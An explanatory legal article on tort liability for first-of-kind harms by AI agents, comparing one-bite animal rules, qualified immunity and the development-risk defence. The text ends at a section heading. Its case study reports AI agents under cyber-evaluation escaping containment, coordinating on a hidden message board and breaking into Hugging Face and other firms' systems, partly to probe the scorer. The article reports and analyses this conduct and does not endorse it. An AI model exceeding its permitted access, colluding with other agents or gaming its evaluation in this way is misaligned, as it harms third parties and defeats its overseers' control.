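# First-of-kind harms from AI agents and liability rules that depend on precedent

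## How liability can depend on what has happened before

Liability is legal responsibility for harm done to someone else, usually met by paying money. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, much of it falls under tort law, the branch of private law that lets injured people sue whoever wronged them, even without a contract between them.

Under many tort rules, liability depends on what has happened before. A court may ask whether similar harm had occurred, whether earlier judges had condemned such conduct, or whether anyone at the time knew enough to recognise the danger. If the answer is no, the defendant may owe nothing. These rules matter for AI agents, which have begun to cause harms that look new. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on outside systems with little human direction. A first-of-kind harm is one whose type, cause or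 legal status had no recognised earlier instance when the defendant acted. The best-documented candidate dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### What liability is for, and what a claimant has to prove

Tort law compensates people for wrongful injuries, deters conduct that may cause them and punishes wrongdoers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., whose 1881 book *The Common Law* shaped much later debate, argued that compensation could not be the purpose of tort law because lawsuits cost too much and help only those victims whose injurer was at fault and can pay. He thought insurance would compensate people better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of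 Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, Holmes accepted two other purposes, holding people responsible for the damage they cause and deterring them from creating dangers.

Whether a first harm should be treated differently from later ones depends partly on what one thinks liability is for. Compensation gives no reason to treat them differently, since the first person a dog bites is hurt as badly as the second. Blame does give a reason if the owner could not have known before the first bite that the dog was dangerous. Deterrence could support either approach. People cannot guard against a danger they cannot imagine, but they have a reason to look for unknown dangers if they expect to pay for the harm.

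The most common claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts have counted between two and five elements of negligence, according to the University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki, but the claimant must always show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, as motorists owe one to pedestrians, and breached it by acting carelessly. The claimant must also have suffered an injury of a kind that the law recognises. This can be an obstacle in computer cases, because courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property.

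The claimant must then pass two tests to connect the breach to the injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Scope of liability, which older cases call proximate cause or remoteness, requires a connection close enough to hold the defendant responsible. According to the Congressional Research Service, defendants are usually responsible only for injuries they could reasonably anticipate.

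Reasonable care is an objective standard. In the leading case, a farmer had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire on its own. His attempt to reduce the risk increased it, and fire spread from the hayrick to his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. An AI developer, the company that builds and trains a model, is likewise judged by what a reasonable developer would have expected, so its engineers' sincere surprise is not in itself a defence.

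Lawyers call that expectation foreseeability. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of that kind. Courts consider foreseeability at more than one stage of a negligence claim, and the result can depend on the stage. Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, a chapter on English law, found no case in which a court had denied that the keeper of an animal owed a duty of care, since anyone can foresee that an animal running wild may hurt somebody. Yet claimants mostly lost. In deciding whether the keeper had breached that duty, judges asked whether a reasonable keeper would have expected what the animal actually did.

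Under strict liability, a person injured by a defective product can usually recover damages from the seller without proving that the seller was careless, partly because a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective.

Under an immunity, by contrast, a claimant may prove a wrong and still recover nothing. In the United States, qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Law is clearly established when it is settled enough, usually by earlier cases with similar facts, that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful. The lack of an earlier case can therefore end a claim under qualified immunity. In negligence, the novelty of a harm is evidence that a careful person would have done nothing differently, and under pure strict liability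 it makes no difference.

### The rule on first bites

The simplest rule that excuses a first harm concerns domestic animals. At common law, an owner was liable for a bite only if he already knew the animal was dangerous. Lawyers call this the *scienter* rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". Americans commonly call it the "one free bite rule", as in the law firm Barclay Damon's *Not Every Dog Gets a Free Bite* (2025).

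The 1940 English case *McQuaker v. Goddard* shows how the rule worked. A zoo visitor was feeding apples to a camel when it bit and crushed his hand. The zoo called experts, who testified that camels are domestic animals with no natural tendency to bite people. The zoo had not known this camel to be dangerous, and the visitor lost. If the zoo had known, it would have been strictly liable, however carefully it kept the camel.

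Courts conclusively presumed that the keeper of a lion knew it was dangerous, so he was liable even for its first attack. The NSW Law Reform Commission's *Report 8*, from Australia, traces the rule to medieval courts, which wanted a practical test of fault, and dates the division into wild and tame animals from about the seventeenth century. Courts classed elephants, bears and monkeys as wild, and camels and bees as domestic. Liability could therefore depend heavily on how a court classified a species, before anyone considered the individual animal.

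Liability also depends heavily on what counts as knowing. The English rule required actual knowledge, although a court once held a father liable based on his nine-year-old daughter's knowledge. New York's version has long extended to owners who *should* have known, and it does not require an earlier bite. Evidence that a dog growled, snapped or bared its teeth may be enough to send a case to trial.

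In 2018, a dog tore the shoulder muscle of Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, as she delivered a package. One of the owners testified that he had never seen the dog growl, but two other postal workers swore that it used to slam into the window when they came to the house, and one of them described it biting at the glass. In *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that a jury could find that the owners should have known the dog was dangerous. The phrase "one free bite" thus overstates the protection owners have, because lesser incidents can count as warning of a worse one.

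The court also allowed victims to sue in ordinary negligence. Since 2006 its own precedent had, with some exceptions, let them recover only if the owner knew of the danger. One of the court's reasons was that a rule that makes liability depend on knowledge gives owners little reason to learn what their animals are likely to do. Similarly, under such a rule, a company that never reviewed how its AI agents behaved in testing would have less knowledge for a claimant to prove. A "should have known" rule weakens the incentive to stay ignorant but doesn't remove it, because the claimant still has to show that there were visible signs of the danger.

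### Three ways for a harm to be new

Under the animal rule, novelty means only that there was no earlier sign of danger. But at least three different things can be missing when a harm is new, and a separate doctrine deals with each.

Sometimes nobody anticipated the harm. The owner of a placid dog has no reason to expect a bite, although anyone who thought about the danger would easily understand it. Negligence law handles such cases through foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have seen the harm coming. Past harm can help show this, but so can growls, near misses and expert warnings.

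In other cases, everyone could predict the harm, but there was no legal rule against the conduct. A police officer who sets a dog on a man with his hands raised knows what the dog will do, but qualified immunity may protect the officer from paying damages if no earlier case with similar facts had established that this was unlawful. Past injuries matter little under this doctrine, since the officer could still be immune after a hundred people had suffered the same bite if no court had ruled on any of those cases. A private company such as OpenAI cannot ordinarily claim this immunity. The doctrine is relevant to AI agents because it is the strictest version of an argument that a developer might also make, that nobody should pay for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

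Some dangers could not have been discovered with the knowledge available at the time. Suppose the dog bit because of a brain disease that no vet could then have detected. For products, some legal systems provide a development-risk defence, the strictest form of the state-of-the-art defence. A producer escapes liability by showing that the state of knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. This is harder than showing that the harm was unexpected, because the defence fails if existing knowledge was enough to find the defect, even if the producer reasonably expected no trouble.

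An event can be new in one of these respects and familiar in the others, so the details of the Hugging Face incident matter.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack computer systems. In each task, an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

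Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet, and on July 11 started breaking into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), "no human directed" these actions. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI was both its developer and its deployer (the party that puts a model to work).

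The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Some recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway.

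OpenAI's first public statement (2026) described models searching Hugging Face's database for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the flags but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them by the intended route. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

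Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from its AI-based monitoring, and announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its user-facing models and datasets. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led to an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI made its role public on July 21. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 had not learned the significance of these observations.

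Other developers then found cases of their own. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model accessed a database with several hundred rows of real company data. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents mainly to operational failure. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. This explains less of the conduct of one older model, which identified its target as probably real and continued.

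On August 5 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during testing. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reported that the partner was Irregular, which had also worked on Anthropic's tests, and that an Irregular spokesperson called it the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote to Meta's chief executive to question the company's containment, its monitoring and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

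The Hugging Face incident has since led to lawsuits. Intentional torts require proof that the defendant meant to cause harm. Because no human ordered the break-in, negligence or strict liability would suit claimants better. Breaking into another company's computers was a familiar wrong well before 2026, but a company whose software does so without being told to fits that category less neatly. A defence that nobody could have discovered the danger is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's own staff saw in May. The remaining question is whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated the harm, and the answer depends to an uncomfortable degree on how the harm is described.

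### How broadly to describe a harm

The level of generality is how broadly or narrowly a court describes an earlier harm or rule when it asks whether a new case resembles it. The same event could be described as "an AI agent broke into a company to find test answers," which was new in July 2026 as far as anyone then knew, or as "software under test damaged a third party," which was not new. The motive in the first description is disputed. A description between these two levels is that an AI system cheated on its task. OpenAI itself pointed to an example of that from a decade ago, in which a game-playing agent kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

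People who described the incident at the time moved between levels of generality without saying so. Hugging Face called the intrusion different from anything it had handled before, but also wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had forecast. OpenAI called it unprecedented. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. None of them was addressing a court, and a label like "unprecedented" has little legal meaning until someone specifies what the event was supposed to be the first example of.

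Two of the English dog cases that Mulheron discusses show that the outcome can depend on which past events the court looks for. In *Whippey v Jones* a Great Dane called Hector bounded into a man running beside a river, who fell down the bank and broke his ankle. The court looked at Hector's own history. He had never jumped up at people, and the most he had done was bark at them from a few metres away, so his owner was not negligent. In *Draper v Hodder* seven Jack Russell terriers attacked a small child and bit him more than a hundred times. Neither the vets nor anyone else could point to a similar attack by Jack Russells. The owner still lost, because he knew the dogs roamed as a pack, and a roaming pack posed a real risk to any small child it met. He would presumably have won if the court had required an earlier attack by the same breed.

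Any harm can look new or familiar depending on how much detail the description includes, and no formula fixes the right level. A broad description does not win the case for the claimant by itself, as another of Mulheron's examples shows. In *McKenny v Foster* a cow climbed over a high gate, jumped a twelve-foot cattle grid and stood in a road, where a car struck it and a passenger died. Every farmer knows that cattle stray onto roads, which is why there was a gate and a grid. The court found no negligence, because nobody could have foreseen that this cow would clear both. OpenAI likewise knew that models under test could do damage outside the test environment, and had isolated them for that reason. The broad description establishes that the danger was known, but whether the barriers were too weak depends on narrower facts about what these particular models could do and what staff had already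 seen them do.

Timing also matters, because a reasonable developer cannot learn from an event that no one has recognised. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an AI agent under test had already broken into a real company's systems, over an internet connection left open by mistake. But nobody knew this until Anthropic identified its cases on July 24. After OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, developers could no longer say that this kind of harm was unknown, even if it is described narrowly. By August 6 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, was introducing the news with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Meta's own liability, though, would depend on what it could have known by the day its model was tested.

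## The case for fair warning, and qualified immunity as its strictest form

Judging Meta by what it could have known on the day of its test follows from an old idea of fairness, that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. This idea supports a defence for first-of-kind harms, because the first person to do something that no court or legislature had condemned could not have looked up the rule and obeyed it. A court that announces the rule afterwards can still apply it to everyone who acts later.

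Unpredictable liability may also make people too cautious. An official who takes a risk on the public's behalf gains little if it goes well but may be sued if it goes badly, so the safest course is often to do nothing. The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), which gave qualified immunity its modern form. *Disqualifying the "Clearly Established" Test* (Perry, 2025), an article critical of the doctrine, says the Court worried that lawsuits would distract officials from their work, deter able people from public office and "dampen the ardor" of those who took it.

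An AI developer could make both arguments. It cannot train a model to obey a rule that does not exist yet, and it might withhold a useful agent for fear of a claim that nobody can foresee. The argument about caution is weaker for a company than for an official, though, because the company profits from risks that turn out well.

### From criminal law to damages

Fair warning is most firmly established in criminal law. The US Constitution forbids legislatures from making conduct a crime after the fact. Courts do not enforce a criminal statute so vague that people have to guess what it means, and they read ambiguous statutes in the defendant's favour. They also may not extend a statute to conduct that neither its text nor any earlier decision had fairly shown it to cover.

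The Supreme Court connected these rules to qualified immunity in *United States v. Lanier* (1997). David Lanier, a state judge in Tennessee, had sexually assaulted women who worked at his courthouse or had business there. A jury convicted him under a federal statute that makes it a crime for officials to wilfully deprive people of their constitutional rights. The statute does not list those rights. An appeals court threw out the convictions, reasoning that Lanier lacked fair warning because the Supreme Court had never recognised the right in question in a case with "fundamentally similar" facts.

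The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. It held that lower court decisions can also give fair warning, and that their facts may differ from those of the defendant's case as long as the earlier law made it apparent that the conduct was unlawful. The Court described qualified immunity as the same standard adapted to civil lawsuits, which gives officials the same protection against damages that everyone has against vague criminal statutes.

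The comparison has a weakness, because a criminal acquittal for lack of warning leaves the victim no poorer, while in a damages claim the victim bears the loss if the defendant does not pay. Most of civil law therefore does not excuse defendants for lack of warning. Armacost (1998), in *Qualified Immunity*, points out that courts almost never excuse people for not knowing the law, and that even criminal courts rarely do. A developer sued for negligence would find it particularly hard to argue that it lacked warning, since the duty to take reasonable care is much older than AI. It could only say that nobody had yet applied the duty to an agent like its own.

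### How a court decides whether an official is immune

Most claims against state and local officials rely on section 1983, part of a statute that Congress passed in 1871 to protect freed slaves. The section lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while acting under state authority. Its text contains no immunities, but the Supreme Court read them into it, reasoning that they were so well established in 1871 that Congress would have expressly abolished them if it had wanted to.

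At first the Court protected police officers who had acted in good faith. *Harlow* replaced good faith with an objective test, under which officials owe damages only if they violated clearly established rights "of which a reasonable person would have known". The Court wanted to let judges dismiss weak claims early, without a trial about what an official had been thinking.

Under qualified immunity, a claim against an official now fails unless the judge finds that the official violated a constitutional or statutory right and that the right was clearly established at the time.

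The second answer depends on how generally the rule is stated. The Supreme Court ruled in *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987) that a court may not deny immunity merely because the general rule was clear, as Underwood's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* summarised the decision for the government in a later case. The claimant has to show that a reasonable officer would have known that the particular search broke the rule. Otherwise, no official who carried out an unreasonable search could ever be immune, because everybody knows that the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

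*Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011) set the standard that courts quote today. Claimants need not find "a case directly on point", but earlier decisions must have put the question "beyond debate". Laurin (2022) notes in *Reading Taylor's Tea Leaves* that the Court used to ask what *a* reasonable official would have understood, and now asks what *every* reasonable official would have understood.

The Court's latest full statement of the test, *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), shows how closely an earlier case must match. In 2015, while police were clearing a sit-in at the Vermont capitol, Sergeant Jacob Zorn twisted Shela Linton's arm behind her back, put pressure on her wrist and lifted her to her feet. She alleged permanent damage to her wrist and shoulder. The appeals court let her claim go to a jury because of a 2004 decision, *Amnesty America v. West Hartford*, in which officers had also used wristlocks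 on passively resisting protesters.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with three justices dissenting. The officers in the earlier case had done other things as well, such as ramming a protester's head into a wall, and the majority saw no sign that they had given a warning first. The earlier court had said only that a jury could reasonably find that those officers broke the law, not that they had. The majority wrote that officers are immune unless they could have read the relevant precedent beforehand and known that it prohibited their specific conduct.

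Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputed the facts as well as the law. She wrote that the officers in *Amnesty America* had reportedly tried persuasion before using force, whereas Zorn applied the first wristlock before he had asked Linton to stand. She accused the majority of in effect demanding an identical case while denying doing so. What the Court required of Linton seems little different from the "fundamentally similar" facts that it had refused to require in *Lanier*. In April the Supreme Court sent another case, *Smith v. Scott*, back to an appeals court to reconsider in light of *Zorn*.

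### How the law can stay unsettled

In *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed judges to decide in either order whether an official violated a right and whether that right was clearly established. A judge who finds that the right was not clearly established can therefore dismiss the claim without deciding whether the official violated it, and later claimants who need a precedent will not get one from that case.

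In *Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019), property owners alleged that police officers had stolen some of the property they seized under a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had never decided whether such a theft violates the Constitution, and courts elsewhere were divided. The Ninth Circuit's *9.41 Qualified Immunity*, a guide for trial judges, explains that the officers should have recognised that stealing was morally wrong but had no clear notice that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The court therefore held the officers immune and left the constitutional question open.

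If other officers in the region steal seized property a year later, their victim can sue and cite *Jessop*, but that decision established only that the law was unclear. The new officers can claim immunity for the same reason as the old ones, and the court can again decline to say whether the theft was unconstitutional, which would leave a third victim in the same position. Stealing is still a crime under state law, and every officer involved knows it, but without a ruling that such theft is unconstitutional, the victims can't recover damages for the violation of a constitutional right.

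A court can end the cycle by answering the constitutional question even when the official will win on immunity. The Ninth Circuit did this in *Olson v. County of Grant* (2025). Olson had allowed police in Idaho to search her phone, and a prosecutor in Oregon then looked through a copy of its data without a warrant. The court held that he was immune, but it also ruled his search unconstitutional to "lay down a marker for future cases". Olson recovered nothing from him, but later plaintiffs in her position can cite the ruling.

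How often courts choose to reach the constitutional question varies by region. Laurin cites a study by the law professors Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker, in which the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, did so 57.6% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the Ninth Circuit. The law therefore develops, but slowly and unevenly, and a claimant cannot make a court decide the question.

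Don Willett, a judge on the Fifth Circuit, has compared qualified immunity to *Catch-22*, since courts treat their own silence as proof that no precedent exists. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Sotomayor Trashes SCOTUS Majority For Cherry-Picking Qualified Immunity Cases To Reverse* (2026), he wrote that officials seem able to escape the consequences of bad behaviour "as long as they were the *first* to behave badly". Negligence law avoids this problem because a jury can find that a developer was careless whether or not any earlier jury has considered similar facts.

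### When the violation is obvious

Claimants do not need a matching precedent if the violation was obvious. The Supreme Court recognised this exception in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), in which guards had handcuffed an Alabama prisoner to a hitching post in the sun. The Court held that officials can be on notice "even in novel factual circumstances". According to Laurin, it did not reject another immunity claim on these grounds for almost twenty years, until *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), in which guards had kept a Texas prisoner in filthy cells for six days.

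Some lower courts took *Taylor* as a sign that general principles would count for more. Others, Laurin found, thought its extreme facts only confirmed that the exception is rare. A case from Arlington, Texas, shows how much room that leaves for disagreement.

In July 2017 a man called the police there because his father, Gabriel Eduardo Olivas, was threatening to kill himself and burn down the family's house. Officers found Olivas with a lighter and a can of gasoline, which he poured over himself. One officer warned the others, "If we tase him, he is going to light on fire." Two of them fired their Tasers anyway. Olivas burst into flames, the house caught fire, and he died of his burns.

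In *Ramirez v. Guadarrama* (2021), the Fifth Circuit held that the officers were immune. According to Perry, the court thought Olivas posed a serious threat to the officers and other people in the house, and it compared the case with earlier ones in which police had shot suicidal people armed with a gun or a knife. The police in those cases had not violated anyone's rights, so the decisions could not clearly establish that the Arlington officers had. Willett and two colleagues thought the violation was obvious and dissented from the court's refusal to rehear the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2022, with three justices dissenting.

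The injury in *Ramirez* was clearly foreseeable, since an officer had predicted it aloud, but no earlier ruling had prohibited what the officers did. The dissenters' case is strong on that point, because it is hard to see what an earlier decision would have taught the officers. But the exception for obvious violations could not resolve the case by itself, because whether a violation is obvious depends on facts such as whether Olivas endangered other people. Judges who believed he did would not find it obvious that the officers had to hold their fire.

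The exception failed again in 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear *Smith v. Kind*. In late November, officers at a Wisconsin prison had put Antonio Smith, who was on hunger strike, naked in a cell for 23 hours while a vent blew in air at 25 to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about −4 to 14 degrees Celsius). The Seventh Circuit (2025) was "troubled" by what he endured and agreed that a jury could find his treatment unconstitutional. It still granted immunity because it had never held such treatment unlawful on closely similar facts. When the Supreme Court turned the case down, Sotomayor (2026) listed precedents the Seventh Circuit already had, including a 2006 decision about a prisoner whom officials had left naked for five days in a cell with cool air blowing through it.

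Even the next prisoner in a freezing cell might not be able to rely on Smith's case. The Seventh Circuit wrote that a jury *could* find a violation, and in *Zorn* the Supreme Court gave an earlier decision little weight because the court there had written the same thing.

Officers do sometimes lose. A week before it turned Smith away, the Court refused to block a suit against a former Los Angeles officer who had shot and killed a man holding a knife, according to *Supreme Court Says Former Los Angeles Police Officer May be Sued* (2026). Supreme Court cases are also a poor guide to how often immunity defeats claims in general, but they show how demanding the test is when a judge applies it strictly.

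### Who can claim the immunity

Qualified immunity protects individual officials from paying damages, but not from court orders to change what they do. Cities cannot claim it, but they have a different protection because section 1983 does not impose vicarious liability, which is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employee. A claimant who sues a city has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation.

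Private companies generally cannot claim the immunity either. The Ninth Circuit requires that a defendant was doing government work. A police officer who worked a second job as a private security guard could not claim the immunity, even though he wore his uniform and his department had approved the job. OpenAI was testing its own models for its own purposes when they attacked Hugging Face, so it has no plausible claim to the immunity.

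A company that works for the government might try a related defence for contractors. GEO, which ran an immigration detention centre in Colorado, invoked it when detainees sued over compulsory cleaning and wages of a dollar a day. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the trial court rejected the defence in 2022 after finding that the immigration agency had not directed those practices. A developer would face a similar difficulty if its agent did something its government customer had not asked for.

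The official who uses the agent is much better placed. Suppose a police department asks an AI agent to find a robber. The agent searches licence-plate records, old photographs and social media, and reports that a certain man did it, but it has confused him with someone with the same name. An officer arrests him because of the report, and he spends a week in jail before anyone notices the mistake.

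If the man sues the officer, he first has to show that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment. An arrest requires probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime, and an officer can have probable cause and still be wrong. The man would therefore need evidence that it was unreasonable to trust the report, such as evidence that the agent often made such mistakes or that a glance at his driving licence would have ruled him out.

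He then has to show that the law was clearly established. The rule that arrests require probable cause is too general to help him. He needs a decision that officers may not arrest someone on the unverified output of a system like this one. The closest case he can find may be one about ShotSpotter, which uses microphones and an algorithm to detect gunfire and has a human analyst review its alerts. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit questioned whether a single alert would justify even a brief stop. But the court did not rule on the point, and locating a noise is quite different from naming a suspect.

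The officer would therefore probably be immune. If the court skipped the constitutional question, the next officer to make the same mistake would probably be immune too. The man would have a better chance if the officer had reason to doubt the report, for instance if witnesses had described a robber thirty years younger. The test is objective, but *Qualified Immunity & Subjective Knowledge* (Preis, 2025) shows that courts already consider what information an officer had.

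Officers who rely on a faulty source can already win immunity in cases that don't involve AI. Roebuck (2026), in *Houston officer who fired fatal shots in no-knock warrant case*, reported that a court had granted immunity to a former officer who opened fire during a raid, because he had good reason to think the warrant was valid. Courts may well treat an official's belief in an AI agent's report the same way.

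The man might do better to sue the city, which is the deployer in this example. Williams did so in *Williams v. City of Chicago*, a case study in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). He had spent nearly a year in jail after an arrest based on a ShotSpotter alert, until prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. In 2023 a judge allowed most of his claims against Chicago to proceed, including the claim that the city's own policies were to blame. Two years earlier, the city's inspector general had reported that only 9.1% of police responses to the alerts produced documented evidence of a gun crime, which the vendor disputes. A report like that helps show that the city knew, or should have known, how far its officers could trust the system.

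Chicago settled a related class action in August 2025 and agreed that an alert alone does not justify a stop. The settlement may change how the city's officers act, but it probably does little to establish the law for anyone else, because most courts look for judicial decisions.

### Whether officers know the cases

An official who could not have known the rule deserves some sympathy. But requiring a precedent with closely matching facts protects officials fairly only if they learn the facts of decided cases. Joanna Schwartz's *Qualified Immunity's Boldest Lie* (2021) examines whether they do so for the use of force, where two Supreme Court decisions set out the general principles. *Graham v. Connor* requires force to be objectively reasonable in the circumstances. *Tennessee v. Garner* forbids police to use deadly force on a fleeing suspect who appears unarmed, unless he poses a serious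 danger. Neither decision is normally specific enough to defeat immunity, so claimants have to find later decisions that apply them to facts like their own.

Schwartz collected hundreds of policies, training outlines and other materials that California law enforcement officers receive. The policy manuals set out the principles of *Graham* and *Garner* but rarely mentioned any decision that applied them. Of 329 training outlines, more than three-quarters cited no such decision. The rest cited them to support other broad principles, for example that officers need not use the least force possible. Trainers also used made-up scenarios, but Schwartz saw no sign that these came from court cases. Some email newsletters describe recent decisions, but their coverage is patchy and officers do not have to read them.

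She adds that better training would not solve the problem, because there are hundreds or thousands of relevant decisions, far too many to teach, and an officer in a struggle will not recall how one differed from another. The law professor John Jeffries, whom Schwartz quotes, compared the doctrine to a one-bite rule that "started over with every change in weather conditions". The study covers one state and one kind of police work, and written outlines cannot show everything an instructor said in class, but the gap is so wide that these limits probably matter little.

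Defenders can reply that the law usually treats people as having notice of any rule they could have looked up. A burglar can be convicted without having read the burglary statute, and *Harlow*'s test likewise concerns what a reasonable official would have known. On this view, Schwartz's finding that police training is thin has no bearing on whether the law was clear. In *Qualified Immunity for Dummies*, Wallentine, a retired police chief writing for a police-training company, argues that officers should not have to predict new legal standards during a tense encounter. Other defenders do not rely on fair warning. According to Laurin, Lawrence Rosenthal accepts that the usual justifications are unpersuasive and supports the immunity because it saves taxpayers the cost of fighting weak claims.

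The answer about notice is a reasonable defence of *Lanier*, but it does not support the narrow matching in *Zorn*. If officers have notice of the law whether or not they have read it, they also have notice of *Graham* and *Garner*, the two decisions their trainers actually teach. Under the doctrine, courts can even disregard warnings that officers did receive. In *Frasier v. Evans* (2021), the federal appeals court in Denver treated officers' training on First Amendment free speech protections as irrelevant to whether the law was clearly established, because only judicial decisions could establish it.

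In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Qualifying Qualified Immunity*, the law professor Nathan Chapman offers a way to preserve fair warning without requiring a closely matching precedent. He would keep officials immune when liability depends on a real change in constitutional doctrine, but would not protect those who acted with malice or broke a criminal law. In other cases, he would ask whether a reasonable official could have predicted liability from the reasons for an existing rule.

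Chapman's example is *Corbitt v. Vickers*. An officer in a family's back yard shot at a dog that threatened nobody, missed, and hit a ten-year-old boy who was lying on the ground, as the police had ordered, about eighteen inches away. The appeals court granted immunity because no earlier case involved an officer who shot at an animal and accidentally hit a person. Chapman replies that gratuitous force is banned because police should not hurt people needlessly, and that any officer could see that this reason applied.

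A developer whose agents break into a stranger's servers would get little help from fair warning in this form. The law forbids people to break into computers because doing so harms the owners, and that reason applies equally when software does it unasked. The developer could still say it had no idea its agents would behave that way, but that is a claim about the facts, which it would not have learned from a precedent.

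## The case for excusing defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer that did not know its agents would misbehave can sometimes make the stronger claim that nobody could have found the problem before it caused harm. In product liability law, this claim is the basis of the development-risk defence, an exception to the strict liability that sellers of defective products normally face.

The first argument for the defence is that the prospect of paying damages gives a producer a reason to fix defects, but nobody can fix a defect that science cannot detect. The only sure way to avoid paying for such a defect is to keep the product off the market, which may leave the public worse off. For example, a new medicine might save thousands of people but injure a few through a mechanism that nobody understands until years later. If the company has to pay for those injuries, it may decide not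 to sell the medicine, even though most patients would have accepted the risk.

Companies usually insure against rare losses, but an insurer needs to estimate how often a harm will occur and how much it will cost, and it can't do either for an undiscovered defect. The claims may also arrive all at once because every copy of the product has the same defect, which is a particular worry with an AI model that millions of people use. The EU's first product liability law, from 1985, let member states cap a producer's liability for deaths and injuries from identical items, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro). Its replacement forbids caps, so a producer without the defence could face unlimited liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered.

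But the injured person could not have discovered the defect either, and the producer chose to sell the product, earned money from it and can add the cost of injuries to its price. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the text of the new EU law as the legislators approved it, cites a "fair apportionment of risk" to justify both strict liability and the defence. The argument about prevention is also weaker than it looks, because companies do much of the research that determines what anyone can discover. A company that had to pay for unknown defects might look harder for them, though people disagree about whether companies respond that way.

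### Industry practice and the limit of knowledge

Lawyers also use the broader name, the state-of-the-art defence, for weaker claims, such as that a company did what its competitors did. Suppose every AI developer tests its agents for a week before release. A developer that does the same has followed industry practice, even if a month of testing would have exposed the defect or a university team had already published a way to find it in an afternoon. Following industry practice can help a defendant show that it took reasonable care, but it does not establish the development-risk defence, which depends on the best knowledge anyone had, inside or outside the industry.

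When a company says nobody could have discovered a defect, it may mean that somebody later invented a safer design. EU law deals with that situation under a separate rule, which says that a product is not defective merely because a better one comes along.

An accident can be the first of its kind even when the defect that caused it was discoverable. In the English case *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), a twelve-year-old boy was fastening a sleeping bag to a pushchair when an elastic strap slipped from his grasp and its metal buckle hit him in the eye. Mothercare argued that in 1990, when it sold the product, nobody had reported an accident like this. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence because scientists had learned nothing new about elastic since 1990, and a simple test at the time would have revealed the danger.

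### The 1985 Directive and the infected blood

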